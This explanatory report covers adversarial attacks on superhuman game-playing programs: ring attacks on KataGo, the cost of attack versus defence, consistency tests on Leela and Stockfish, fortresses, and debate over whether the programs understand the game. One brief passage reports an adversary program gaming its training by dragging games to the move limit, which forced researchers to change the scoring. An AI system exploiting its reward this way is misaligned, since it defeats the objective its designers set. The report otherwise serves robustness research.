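The improvement is large, and it came without loss of strength or special training on rings. But Ju and colleagues tested ResTNet only against an adversary trained to beat KataGo, so nobody knows how it would do against one trained to beat ResTNet. KataGo's May 2023 network resisted the same adversary even better, but a retrained version of the adversary still won nearly half its games against that network.

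Tseng and colleagues suggest other defences they did not test. A program could train against a varied population of opponents instead of copies of itself, which might expose errors like the ring without anyone having to find them first. It could also keep learning while an adversary trains against it.

### What attack and defence cost

The table compares the attacks in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, including the one by Wang and colleagues. Each adversary started from an earlier one. The fourth column gives the extra training in GPU-days, and the last gives the total training compute, including the earlier adversary's, as a share of the compute used to train the program under attack.

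| Program under attack | Attack | Win rate (visits) | Extra GPU-days | Total cost, as share of program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 47% (4,096) | 1,155 | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65% (4,096) | 1,098 | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% (512) | 1,697 | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 75% (4,096) | 293 | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 59% (4,096) | 1,005 | 26% |
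| After nine rounds | Splitting a joint | 81% (512) | 1,237 | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Passing first | 91% (512) | 211 | 9% |
| Transformer | Ring | 78% (65,536) | 409 | 467% |

The relative compute in the last row is high mainly because the transformer had so little training. In absolute terms, most of the attacks needed around 1,000 extra GPU-days or less. The larger-ring attack needed 293, which would take about ten days on 30 of the GPUs the researchers used as their standard.

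Defending against a known attack takes less compute than training an adversary. Over the nine rounds, training the network took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. The same is probably true of Wu's repairs. KataGo received roughly 10,400 GPU-days of training between its last network without ring positions and the December 2023 network. If 0.3 per cent of that went into games starting from rings, the repair took about 30 GPU-days, while the attack that got past it took 1,098.

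However, a defender who wants to find the errors first has to train the adversaries as well, and so needs more compute than the attacker. The defender also has to guard against every variant of the attack, while the attacker needs only one that works. Tseng and colleagues therefore think the balance favours attackers, even though each repair takes little compute.

Counting GPU-days also leaves out human effort. For example, the gift adversary at one stage learned to drag games out to the move limit with ko fights, which happened in 59 per cent of its training games. The researchers had to change the scoring twice to stop it.

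Defending by searching deeper also takes a lot of computation. The researchers found that the repaired programs needed more extra search visits to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat copies of themselves that used a fixed number of visits.

### KataGo in late 2026

After these tests, KataGo's developers announced support for transformers on its training site on 29 July 2026, describing them as stronger and more efficient than all earlier KataGo networks. The new transformers therefore don't share the drawback of FAR AI's, which was weaker than a convolutional network given the same computation. The first transformers joined the main training run on 25 August, and by November the highest-rated network was one of them. The developers think training problems are still holding the transformers back.

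The site's announcements don't mention tests against adversaries. Nobody appears to have published an attempt to train an adversary against the 2026 transformers, or against any KataGo network newer than May 2024. KataGo introduced a larger type of network that month, but Tseng and colleagues left it out because they would have had to change their software to run it. The newest networks may be much more robust than those in the table, but there is no systematic evidence either way. FAR AI's experiment is a reason not to assume that switching to transformers is enough, though the new networks may do better than FAR AI's, which was much weaker and was trained without ring positions.

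Morse told Lantz in August 2026 that the ring attack no longer works against KataGo, because training has patched its most obvious forms. This fits the results against the original adversary. But Morse was talking about people who try the well-known trick, so his remark is little evidence of what a newly trained adversary could do. He fully believes that KataGo misjudges many other kinds of position. He says the ring became famous because people could understand it easily, and that other weaknesses may be much harder to describe.

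### Is KataGo running out of weaknesses?

Morse doesn't find these weaknesses very interesting, because they affect only the current version of KataGo and its developers can train them away. Some results support him. Wu's repairs cut one attack's win rate from 65 per cent to 3 and another's from 91 to zero. The second set of repairs also took effect faster than the first, which had needed several hundred million training steps. No later attack has matched the original adversary's 97 per cent win rate at 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board*, FAR AI's summary, says that the December 2023 network was harder to attack, though its defences were still incomplete. On this reading, each repair removes some of the remaining errors, and finding the next one will eventually take more effort than most people would put in.

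The other reading is that attackers can keep finding new attacks with a modest amount of computation, and the figures for KataGo's successive networks fit this better. At 4,096 visits, the best ring attack won 47 per cent of games against the May 2023 network, 65 per cent against the December network and 75 per cent against the May 2024 network. The extra training used for each attack fell from 1,155 GPU-days to 1,098 and then 293. If KataGo had been running out of weaknesses, the win rates should have fallen and the amount of training risen. Three attacks are too few to establish a trend, and the later adversaries had the advantage of starting from one that had already beaten a repaired network. The researchers also think the 1,098 GPU-days partly reflect a slow training schedule and bad luck. Still, up to May 2024 there was no sign that ring attacks on KataGo were getting harder to find.

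The two readings differ mainly on whether KataGo is learning a general way to judge rings or accumulating examples. Until 2024 it seemed to be accumulating examples, because changing the ring's size or the shape inside it was enough to make the attack work again. More examples might still eventually produce a general method, and a stronger network might need fewer of them.

A weakness that disappears a few months after its discovery is a minor problem for someone who uses KataGo to study ordinary games. It matters more to someone whose opponent has trained an adversary in private, because Wu can add a position to the training data only after someone has shown it to him.

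## Altered positions and planned traps in chess and other games

Training an adversary can take a thousand GPU-days, but other ways to find a program's errors take less computation. Testers can change a position in a way that shouldn't affect its assessment and see whether the program's answer changes. They can also set up positions that people judge easily and programs misjudge. Human opponents have found further errors just by playing.

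### Positions that must have the same value

We can't check a superhuman program's evaluation of a difficult position directly, because nobody knows the right answer. But if two positions must have the same value and the program rates them differently, at least one rating is wrong. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) used this idea to test Leela at 400 visits.

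The tests changed chess positions in four ways. Playing a player's only legal move can't change who should win. Playing the program's own recommended move should leave the position's value about the same. If the two sides swap positions, the player to move should have the same chances as before. Rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to the game when there are no pawns and nobody can castle.

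On Leela's scale of −1 to +1, a difference of 0.5 equals the gap between an even position and one where the player expects to score 75 per cent.

| Change | Positions tested | Evaluations more than 0.25 apart | More than 0.5 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 200,000 | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the recommended move | 400,000 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.05% | 0.01% |
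| Swapping the two sides | 400,000 | 0.01% | Below 0.01% |

Rotations and reflections have the highest rate partly because of the test's design. The researchers compared each board with seven altered versions and counted the largest difference. They also generated these boards at random, with four pieces a side, while the other positions came from the middle of master games. Leela does best when the sides swap, probably because AlphaZero-style chess networks receive the board from the point of view of the player to move, so the input is almost the same for both positions.

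Rotating or reflecting a board wrongly changed Leela's estimated chance of winning by up to 69 percentage points. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at zero because White now had a mating attack.

More search makes Leela more consistent. With a single visit, 11.2 per cent of recommended moves changed the evaluation by more than 0.25. The share fell to 0.5 per cent at 100 visits and 0.03 per cent at 3,200. Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm to search for inconsistencies. It kept the boards on which Leela's evaluations were least consistent, exchanged pieces between them and made small random changes. With Leela at 1,600 visits, it found differences above 0.75 in 0.08 to 0.2 per cent of boards, compared with 0.01 per cent for random sampling.

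A program can pass these checks and still play badly. One that rated every position as even would never contradict itself.

### Why Stockfish contradicts itself

Stockfish also failed all four checks, but its error rates aren't comparable with Leela's because it reports a win as certain much sooner. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, concluded that such tests are not yet an effective way to find faults in Stockfish. They repeated an earlier study that had found many contradictions, often in random positions or checkmate problems, when Stockfish looked only ten half-moves ahead.

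The original results held up under the original conditions. Even by the study's loosest standard, which ignores differences of up to a pawn, swapping the sides produced contradictory evaluations in about 10 per cent of positions, compared with about 1 per cent of positions from real games. Martin and colleagues also let Stockfish search 200 realistic positions for up to 15 minutes each. In every one, the contradiction disappeared for good beyond some search depth.

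Below that depth, contradictions can appear at one search depth and disappear at the next. In a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games, Stockfish searching 20 half-moves deep put White ahead by 0.66 pawns. With the sides swapped, it put Black ahead by 2.17. The two evaluations agreed at 19 half-moves and again at 21.

The researchers traced most of the differences to the order in which Stockfish lists the legal moves. Reflecting the board changes that order, which affects the lines Stockfish examines before it stops. When they forced the same order on the original and reflected boards, most of the differences vanished. They regard the contradictions as a normal effect of the search, not a bug. Someone who stops the search at 20 half-moves still gets at least one wrong answer, but a deeper search will correct it. KataGo's misjudgement of rings is more serious because it can persist after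 millions of visits.

### Unfamiliar boards and language models

Some recent tests cover systems that play chess without search. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer to imitate Stockfish's choice of move in more than 500 million positions. They first removed every position that could arise only through pawn promotion, such as one with three white queens.

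The network almost always made legal moves on the kinds of board excluded from its training, but the moves were much worse. On ordinary positions, its move was among Stockfish's top ten 94 per cent of the time. With extra pieces of one type, this fell to 43 per cent. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, 90 per cent of its moves were legal but only 14 per cent were in the top ten.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six general-purpose language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to evaluate 500 pawnless positions before and after rotating the board 180 degrees. Even the most consistent model gave evaluations within three pawns of each other for only 10.6 per cent of the pairs. The models often rejected the rotated positions as illegal, and in 818 answers they wrongly reported that one side had more than one king. They were misreading the text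 that described the board, which is a more basic problem than misjudging a position. Five of the six models answered without a separate reasoning step, so the results may be a poor guide to the stronger models of late 2026.

In small games, testers can check a program's moves directly against an exact solution. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) does this for AlphaZero-style programs in Connect Four and Chomp, a game of eating squares from a chocolate bar. It counts play as perfect only if the program chooses an optimal move from every legal position, including those the program would never reach by itself.

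### Extra stones that don't matter

Go has no forced moves like those in chess, but a tester can add stones that don't affect the result. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) took positions from recorded games and added either one stone or one of each colour, without changing whose turn it was. The stones usually went deep inside territory that one player already controlled. The researchers accepted only additions that changed KataGo's estimate of the chance of winning, at 800 visits, by 10 percentage points or less.

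The attack succeeded if the program chose a good move in the original position but one at least 50 percentage points worse in the altered position. In one example, KataGo could capture a large white group and win. After the researchers added two irrelevant stones, it saved four of its own stones instead.

The table gives the share of 19 AlphaGo Zero games in which they found at least one such position for KataGo.

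| KataGo's visits | One added stone | Two added stones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% |

These percentages count games, so they make the errors look more common than they are. At 50 visits, the researchers ran KataGo on about 89,000 positions per game, or 1.7 million in all, and succeeded in 13 games, roughly once for every 130,000 positions. Fifty visits is also far fewer than the thousands KataGo uses in serious play, which the test didn't cover. The sharp fall between 25 and 50 visits suggests that the attack would be much harder at that level.

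Lan and colleagues asked three amateurs to check 100 of the examples, and they quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90 per cent of cases. After seeing the original move as a hint, the amateurs also recognised every bad move that a network had chosen without search. They recognised only 70 per cent of the bad moves chosen with search, because these mistakes were subtler.

The networks fail partly because they give too much weight to the latest moves. An added stone counts as a recent move and shifts the policy away from the part of the board that matters. When the researchers averaged KataGo's policy over two different orders of the same moves, the success rate of attacks with one added stone fell from 84 to 58 per cent. Attacks with two stones still succeeded in 89 per cent of games.

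### Fortresses and Penrose's position

In chess, a fortress is a defensive position that the stronger side cannot break into, however many extra pieces it has. A person can often see this, but a program that relies on its material advantage will score the position as winning. Searching deeper may not help, because the program makes the same error in every position it examines, as with rings of stones in Go.

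The physicist Roger Penrose composed an extreme example. White has a king and a few pawns against a queen, two rooks and three bishops, but the pawns permanently lock in Black's queen and rooks, and all three bishops move only on dark squares. White draws by keeping the king on light squares, where no bishop can attack it. The game is drawn once each side has made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which may be a hundred half-moves beyond the position where a program's search starts.

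According to ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* (2017), the new Penrose Institute published the position as a problem that would defeat a computer but people could solve. ChessBase wasn't convinced by the reasoning behind the experiment. The position shows a weakness in chess programs, but a programmer could fix it fairly easily. A contributor to the forum thread *Penrose Puzzle* points out that once a program recognises which pieces can never move, it only has to analyse a king and three bishops.

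The Spanish grandmaster Miguel Illescas, who had worked with the Deep Blue team, proposed a more general method. ChessBase's *On human and computer intelligence in chess (with solution!)* quotes him as saying that there is no win if several of the best moves have exactly the same evaluation and that evaluation stays stable. He suspected that programmers hadn't tried this because they were lazy or because fortresses are so rare.

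### A team of different AlphaZero players

Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, tested whether a varied team of programs could solve positions that defeat a single program. They trained ten versions of AlphaZero within one network. Nine received a bonus for putting their pieces on different squares from the other versions, while the tenth tried only to win. When they worked as a team, all ten searched the position, and a fixed rule used the values they found to pick which version's answer to use.

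One test set had 53 positions, made up of Penrose's, other fortresses and variations on both. A program had to evaluate each position roughly correctly, usually as a draw. Another set had 200 puzzles that computer-chess enthusiasts had collected because they were hard for programs. AlphaZero and the team used 100 million visits per position, and Stockfish had 20 minutes.

| Player | Fortresses and Penrose positions | Hard puzzles |
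|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 45% | 66% |
| Team, using its own choice of player | 50% | 78% |
| Team, if any player was right | 55% | 84% |
| Stockfish 8 | 32% | 74% |
| Stockfish 15 | 57% | 88% |

Variety helped a lot with the hard puzzles but little with fortresses. On the fortress set, the player that tried only to win scored 50 per cent, the same as choosing among all ten players. When the researchers used results from other games to choose a player for each opening, the team was about 50 Elo stronger than AlphaZero in ordinary games from unbalanced openings.

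The researchers also let a smaller AlphaZero start half its training games from the test positions, without giving it the solutions. It learned to evaluate 96 per cent of the Penrose set correctly. When they held back 17 positions at random, it got 88 per cent of those right, because it had practised on similar positions. But when they held back Penrose's original position and all its variations, it got only 12 per cent of those right. KataGo's early training on rings had a similar result.

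### Which programs still misjudge fortresses?

The results for Stockfish 15 are now dated, as are tests of Leela from 2021. In the Leela tests, grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson found that even Leela's best network failed on some fortresses after a million visits. Sometimes it hardly searched the right move, and sometimes it chose that move but still evaluated the position incorrectly.

In a more recent example, from a game in April 2025, Stockfish evaluated its position against Leela as almost certainly winning. The Spectator describes how Leela then gave up its queen to set up a fortress that people could recognise at once but Stockfish could not. Leela had foreseen the idea, so at least one leading program can recognise some fortresses. Stockfish still won the match.

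Stockfish 18 followed in January 2026, and *The Future of AI*, a secondary source, reports that it detects fortresses better. Nobody seems to have published a systematic test of Stockfish 18 or 19, or of Leela's latest networks, on positions like these, so it is unclear how much of the weakness remains.

### Long ladders in Go

A ladder in Go is easy for a beginner to follow, but it can cross the whole board. If it runs diagonally for 15 lines, each side plays about 30 moves, and a single stone in the far corner can decide the result. People usually trace the diagonal by eye. A network without search has to connect two distant parts of the board, and a search has to follow about 60 half-moves unless the policy recognises nearly all of them as forced.

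DeepMind reported in 2017 that AlphaGo Zero, an early self-play network, understood ladders only well into its training, although they are among the first things human players learn. David Wu avoided much of the problem in KataGo by calculating ladders with ordinary code and giving the network the results. A 2025 comparison by Ju and colleagues showed that networks that have to read ladders by themselves still have this weakness.

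### Errors that opponents found in play

The best-known human success against a strong program is Lee Sedol's 78th move in the fourth game of his 2016 match with AlphaGo. According to Hu and colleagues, AlphaGo had not predicted the move and then made an error, which led to its only loss of the match. DeepMind said AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a person playing the move at about one in 10,000, low enough for its search to neglect it.

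The game record leaves no doubt about what happened, but Lee didn't find a repeatable method, unlike Kellin Pelrine, who later found one using rings of stones. The loss is therefore good evidence that AlphaGo could go badly wrong after an unexpected move, but a single game is too little to estimate how often it did.

Chess players did have a repeatable method against programs, which was to lock the pawns together so that tactics mattered less, then wait. A program that evaluates its position as better will avoid a draw, and may weaken that position to keep the game going. Zahavy and colleagues describe how Hikaru Nakamura used this method in 2008 against Rybka, then the leading program. He closed the position and offered sacrifices until Rybka pressed too hard and lost. More recently, he drew with the program Mittens in a similar way. Both games are on record, but successes like these became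 rare as programs improved. Pablo Restrepo drew blocked games with Leela in 2025, but he had an extra rook, so his draws don't show that the method still works in even games.

Video games have produced similar cases, all now several years old. In January 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar won ten games of StarCraft II against two professionals, then lost a live game to one of them, Grzegorz Komincz. He kept attacking its base with a few units from a flying transport, and AlphaStar kept turning its whole army around to deal with them. The version that lost was newly trained and had a more restricted view of the map, so its weakness may not have been typical.

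OpenAI Five, which played the team game Dota 2, played against the public over a few days in April 2019. It lost 42 of 7,257 games, a win rate of 99.4 per cent. The losses are well documented, but explanations of how the winning teams beat it are mostly anecdotal. Some teams may have found a real weakness, and others may just have played unusually well.

### How much the errors cost

Consistency checks find errors easily, but few of the errors would lose a game. Suppose Leela makes 60 moves in a game at 400 visits, and each has the 0.03 per cent chance of a large contradiction that Fluri and colleagues measured for recommended moves. About 1.8 per cent of its games would contain one. At 3,200 visits, the figure would be below 0.6 per cent. Not every contradiction means that the move was bad, and the opponent would also have to exploit the mistake.

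The Go positions with extra stones are harder to turn into wins because nobody has shown how to steer a game towards them. Lan and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation of their method. A trained adversary has to steer the game from the first move, which is one reason it takes so much longer to train, but it can then win nearly every game.

People disagree about how much fortresses matter. Illescas thought they were too rare for programmers to bother with. The LessWrong post *Generalisation isn't actually that important* describes one that came up ten moves into the analysis of a position. It argues that because fortresses do occur in games, developers have almost certainly tried to deal with them.

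A wrong evaluation also does no harm if the program still plays the right move. In the Penrose discussion, the chess programmer Dann Corbit guessed that every strong program would misjudge the position but draw it in play. This is plausible where all of White's moves draw, as in some of the variations. But in the original position, White loses by moving the king to a dark square, and the smaller AlphaZero that Zahavy and colleagues examined couldn't tell the good king moves from the bad ones.

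Errors can do more harm when people rely on a program's analysis. In the eighth game of the 2004 world championship match, Vladimir Kramnik followed preparation that a program had evaluated as winning for him. A deeper search would have shown that Peter Leko's attack on the king would succeed first, and Kramnik lost. Programs now solve that position easily, but a player who stops the analysis too early can still make the same mistake.

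## Do these failures show that a program lacks understanding?

Some researchers have concluded from the ring attack that Go programs don't really understand Go. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Anyone who understands Go can tell whether a surrounded group is safe, at least in simple cases.
2. KataGo and similar programs can't do this when the group forms a ring.
3. Therefore these programs don't understand Go. They win by matching patterns that happen to work in ordinary positions.

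Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote Wang and colleagues' paper, has made the clearest argument that the programs lack understanding. In The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* of 3 March 2023, he said that they had never learned what a group of stones is or when one is alive. He said they had perhaps learned "many fragmentary approximations to the concept" that cover the usual cases. In his view, the programs only appear to be good at Go, though very convincingly.

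Russell wrote for his research centre in *Progress Report* (2023) that such programs don't really understand Go "in the traditional sense", but he didn't say what that sense is. He made a weaker claim in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), telling a US Senate subcommittee that apparently superhuman performance may sometimes be illusory because a system may fail in situations unlike its training data. Someone could accept this claim about how far a skill extends and still say that KataGo understands most of Go.

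Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, writes in *David beats Go-liath* that he had always wondered whether AlphaGo "really and deeply understood Go". He concludes that we can never be sure such systems will generalize to new circumstances, but he too stops short of arguing that their failures show a lack of understanding.

Russell told The Innovator that, before the team developed the attack, two of his students, Michael Dennis and Adam Gleave, expected to find positions that the programs would misjudge. They built one by hand, and all the programs they tried chose the wrong move. The position was too contrived to arise in a real game, so the team trained an adversary to look for one that could. The students' hypothesis therefore passed a test it could have failed. But they had predicted only that some positions would defeat the programs, a much weaker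 claim than Russell's conclusion.

### How much one kind of failure can prove

The argument needs the words "in simple cases", because no player can judge every group. Professionals misjudge complicated fights, and nobody concludes from this that they don't understand Go. A ring with three liberties is simple by human standards, even though people rarely meet one. In the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, David Wu says that a notable large ring appears only once every few years in top professional play and usually makes the Go news. People can judge rings well with so little practice because they know what a liberty is and can count liberties on a shape they have never seen.

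The claim that programs can't judge rings is also true, at least of the networks that researchers have attacked, but it covers very little of the game. KataGo correctly judges most groups that surround other groups, as long as the surrounding stones don't link up in a loop. It also judges whole positions better than people do. Morse told Lantz about a game between two copies of KataGo in which he thought the losing side had overlooked a clever move some 50 moves ahead. The program's records showed that its search had found the move and that it had allowed the move because doing so was the most complicated way to try to avoid losing by a point.

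A player can understand some parts of a game and not others. If understanding means judgement that carries over to unfamiliar positions, KataGo shows a lot of it in the opening but showed very little around rings. Russell's phrase about fragmentary approximations may describe this well, but people use approximations too. Lantz recalls Toshiro Kageyama's complaint, in a well-known Go textbook, that learners want a rule of thumb for ladders because they don't like reading them out move by move. But a person can still read out the moves when the rule looks doubtful.

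Misjudging ring-shaped groups matters more than a gap in opening knowledge would, because every fight in Go depends on which groups are alive. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes learning the game as largely learning to recognise liberties, live groups and dead groups, and its author had been certain that the programs had learned these concepts soundly. The error is good evidence that the programs' version of a basic concept is faulty, but not that they lack the concept, since a program without it couldn't beat professionals.

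Researchers can also measure a program's mastery one topic at a time. Husna and Müller (2024), in *Analysing KataGo*, built a collection of endgame puzzles for which a solver can calculate the exact score and the best moves. They tested how closely KataGo approached perfect play with different networks and amounts of search. Unlike a single verdict about understanding, tests like this can show where a program falls short and by how much.

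### Errors of the network, the search and the rules

An error by the network alone is poor evidence about the whole program if the search corrects it. The pass and gift attacks are therefore weak evidence for Russell's argument, because both depend on particular rules and fail against moderately deep search. The ring attack still works against much deeper search, and it works under any scoring system because the captured stones come off the board during play.

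Bram Cohen, the creator of BitTorrent, thinks the fault lies in how the network and the search interact. He points out in *The weakness of AI Go programs* that a person can read out a local fight and then change their opinion of the whole board. A Go program's search uses the network's judgements, but the network can't take in what the search finds during a game. Cohen therefore regards the ring error as a sign of a general limitation that developers can't simply patch.

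He adds that people can work out separate parts of a fight and add up the results, while a search has to consider the moves in every order. If White has to fill six liberties, in any order, a person can count to six, but a search faces 720 possible orders (6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), and Black's replies multiply that number further. A program can save work by recognising when different orders lead to the same position, but it still has far more to examine than a person who counts.

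Cohen's account leaves out training, where the network does learn from the search. This learning is slow and only helps with positions that come up in the training games. KataGo also has a small link of the kind he wants, since ordinary code reads ladders and passes the results to the network. His explanation is compatible with Wu's view that rings were too rare in the training data, because a network that hasn't learned about rings in training can't learn about them from the search during a game.

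Deep search eventually finds the right answer in many ring positions, but only with an enormous amount of computation. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* defines robustness partly by whether a program can overcome a weakness efficiently by computing for longer. KataGo does badly by that standard, because an amateur can solve the same problem by counting a few liberties.

### What a player learns from losing

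People have blind spots too, but they can learn from a defeat. A player who loses a large ring of stones can see what went wrong and defend the next one, perhaps even in the same game. KataGo's network doesn't change while it plays, so it started every game against Kellin Pelrine with the same misjudgement.

The comparison is a little unfair, because people choose to run the network in a fixed state. KataGo can learn, but only when its developers train it. A fairer comparison is between a person who has been shown the trick and a network that has trained on it. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, people can easily teach novices to defend against the ring attack, whatever the shape inside the ring. The networks trained on rings still lost most of their games to adversaries using new variants.

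These results support Russell's view better than the original attack did. The original failure may have come from lack of experience with rings, but a player who has seen a great many and still fails when the shape changes probably hasn't learned the general rule. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the networks fail to represent a feature that amateurs learn easily, though this conclusion applies only to networks up to May 2024.

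*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* asks whether KataGo almost has the right concepts, with one or two bugs, or whether attackers will always find another error however many the developers fix. The post treats the ring error as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different kinds of minds tend to arrive at the same concepts when they learn about the same things. The retraining results, in which attackers repeatedly succeeded with new kinds of ring, make the "one or two bugs" answer less likely, though all those rings may exploit a single deep fault.

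The evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis is mixed. Several teams trained their Go programs separately, and all the programs learned to misjudge rings. The programs seem to have learned much the same concept as each other, but not the one that people use. However, they also share most of their design and training method, so the similarity may come more from the method than from Go itself.

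### Would it be fair to do this to a person?

Morse objects that looking for KataGo's mistakes is "not really about Go". He told Lantz that every player makes mistakes and that training an opponent to find Shin Jin-seo's wouldn't be interesting. In his view, KataGo is just a very good Go player, and anyone who really wants to find its errors will succeed. Shin has sometimes said in commentaries on his own world championship games that a move KataGo recommends is a mistake and that another is better.

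The ring errors are much larger than these. Morse says that losing one point can almost count as a severe mistake at Shin's level. KataGo can lose more than 80 points when it loses a ring, and the original adversary could cause this in nearly every game. If Shin lost like that even once, he would surely avoid the same position in the next game.

Programs from several independent teams also share the error, so it isn't specific to one program. Human professionals have shared errors as well. They changed many of their openings after 2016 because they learned better moves from programs, but the old openings had probably lost them only a few points a game.

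Although Morse is right that people learn little from the ring attack about playing Go well, it can show how a program judges positions. If two methods of counting liberties give the same result in every normal game and differ only on a ring, a tester has to set up a ring to find out which one the program uses.

### What should "superhuman" mean?

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* originally had a title saying that Go was no longer "solved". Readers objected that solving a game means working out the result of perfect play, which nobody has done for Go. The author replied that people in AI often use the word loosely for games where programs have become superhuman, but changed the title anyway. The new title has a similar problem, because people use "superhuman" in several ways.

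| What "superhuman" might mean | Does KataGo qualify? |
|---|---|
| It beats the best players in normal even games | Yes |
| No person can beat it, even after studying its weaknesses | Not in 2023; unclear for the 2026 networks |
| It judges every position at least as well as a good human player | No |
| It plays perfectly | No |

The author wants "superhuman" to mean that no person can beat the program, however they prepare. On this view, the match score counts even if the winner learned the trick from a computer. The author suggests talking about Go more as people talk about StarCraft, where programs have beaten top professionals without settling whether they are superhuman. Critics of the title credited the win to the algorithm instead of the player. Most researchers, including Wang and colleagues, call a program superhuman if it beats the best players in normal games.

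Ratings support the researchers' usage but can't settle whether a prepared person could win. Russell gave The Innovator approximate ratings of 5200 for KataGo, 3800 for the best human player and 2300 for Pelrine. The best player's expected score per game is then

1 / (1 + 10^((5200 − 3800)/400)) = 0.0003

or about one point in 3,200 games. For Pelrine the formula predicts one point in roughly 18 million games. He won 14 out of 15 against a version of KataGo.

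Some descriptions exaggerate in the other direction, making the attack sound too easy. Russell told the Senate that an average human player could beat these programs with an unusual style of play. Pelrine is far above average, and according to the post, its readers probably couldn't do it. The attack may be easy to explain, but a player has to survive against KataGo on the rest of the board while setting it up.

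### Chess concepts inside AlphaZero

Failures show the limits of a program's knowledge. Researchers can also examine the network directly to find out what it has learned. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath and colleagues looked for human chess concepts in a network trained without any human games.

They used probes, which are simple formulas that try to calculate a concept from the network's activations, the numbers inside it. For example, the concept might be how many points of material one side is ahead. In its basic form, a probe is a weighted sum:

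estimate = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Here z₁ to zₙ are the activations in one layer. The researchers fit b and the weights w on one set of positions, then check the estimates on others. If a formula this simple gives accurate estimates, the network must already have computed most of the concept, since the formula can compute little itself.

McGrath and colleagues found that probes could accurately estimate many human concepts from AlphaZero's trained network, although its training had not rewarded it for thinking like a person. When they compared versions of the network from different stages of training, they found that many concepts became easy to estimate at about the time when AlphaZero's knowledge of openings was developing fastest. As a check, they looked for patterns in the activations without starting from a list of concepts, and several of those patterns also made sense to people.

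The results count against the idea that AlphaZero only memorised positions. But a successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses the concept to choose its moves, or that the concept holds up in strange positions. Suppose someone built a probe for whether a Go group is safe and tested it on one position from each of 10,000 natural games. By Wu's estimate, fewer than ten of those games would contain a large ring that isn't already safe for some other reason. The probe could be wrong about every such ring and still be 99.9 per cent accurate.

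In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't. They first compared AlphaZero's games with human games and found features that appeared only in AlphaZero's. They then searched its network for new concepts without human labels. Each candidate concept was a direction in the network's activation space that involved only a few activations. They found good examples by using earlier versions of AlphaZero to select complex positions.

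Four of the world's top grandmasters studied positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four got better at solving similar positions. With only four people, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from practice. The method would also miss any concept that a single direction can't capture, and one plan on the board may combine several concepts. The grandmasters' aims also differed somewhat from AlphaZero's training objective, which was to evaluate the current position as accurately as possible.

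If a grandmaster can learn an idea from AlphaZero and use it in new positions, the idea must be fairly general, though the grandmaster may be the one who generalized it. Pelrine, for example, learned the ring attack from an adversary program that rarely beat Leela Zero, then won most of his own games against Leela Zero. People can therefore learn an idea from a program that can't apply it widely.

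The two chess studies and the ring attack concern different games and different programs, so nobody has yet compared both kinds of evidence in one network. Someone could build a probe that reads from KataGo's network whether a group is alive, then test it on rings. If the probe failed only on rings, the network's concept of a living group would probably be faulty. If the probe was right while KataGo's evaluation was wrong, the network would contain the information but not use it. The channels that Wang and colleagues linked to the ring error would be a good place to start.

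### From Go to other AI systems

Wang and colleagues conclude from their attack that making a system more capable isn't enough to make it robust. They chose KataGo because they expected it to be especially hard to exploit. It is far stronger than people, whereas the language models of 2023 were still worse than people at many tasks. It also learned by playing against an opponent that was trying to win, and it checks its moves with a search. They argue that if such a program still has serious weaknesses, many other systems probably do too.

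Tseng and colleagues give two more reasons to expect Go programs to be robust. An attacker can only play legal moves, whereas someone attacking an image classifier or a language model can change the input in far more ways. Go also has no built-in conflict between playing well in general and playing well against an attacker, while image classifiers can become less accurate on ordinary pictures when developers make them harder to fool.

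The Go results refute the claim that superhuman ability guarantees robustness, since one counterexample is enough, but they don't show how common such weaknesses are elsewhere. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable and recommend testing the attack on strong programs in other games. Some training methods are designed more directly to produce play that no opponent can exploit. One of them, counterfactual regret minimisation, produced a program that beat professional poker players.

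The tests also gave the attacker unusually good conditions. KataGo had one narrow task and a network that never changed during the attack, and the adversary could play a million games against it in private. The operator of an online service could look for repeated attempts and update the system in response. A language model can also read a warning about a trick, while KataGo can't be warned about a ring in words, though experiments in Go can't show whether a language model would act on the warning.

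In the interview with The Innovator, Russell went further and said that the same thing was probably happening with language models, "except worse". His example was a chatbot that correctly said an elephant is bigger than a cat, then said that neither is bigger than the other. According to Russell's testimony, the exchange took place in December 2022 and the chatbot was ChatGPT. The example shows that one early model could contradict itself on a simple matter, but it is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. The Go results don't strengthen the example, because the Go programs and language models learned from different data and in different ways.

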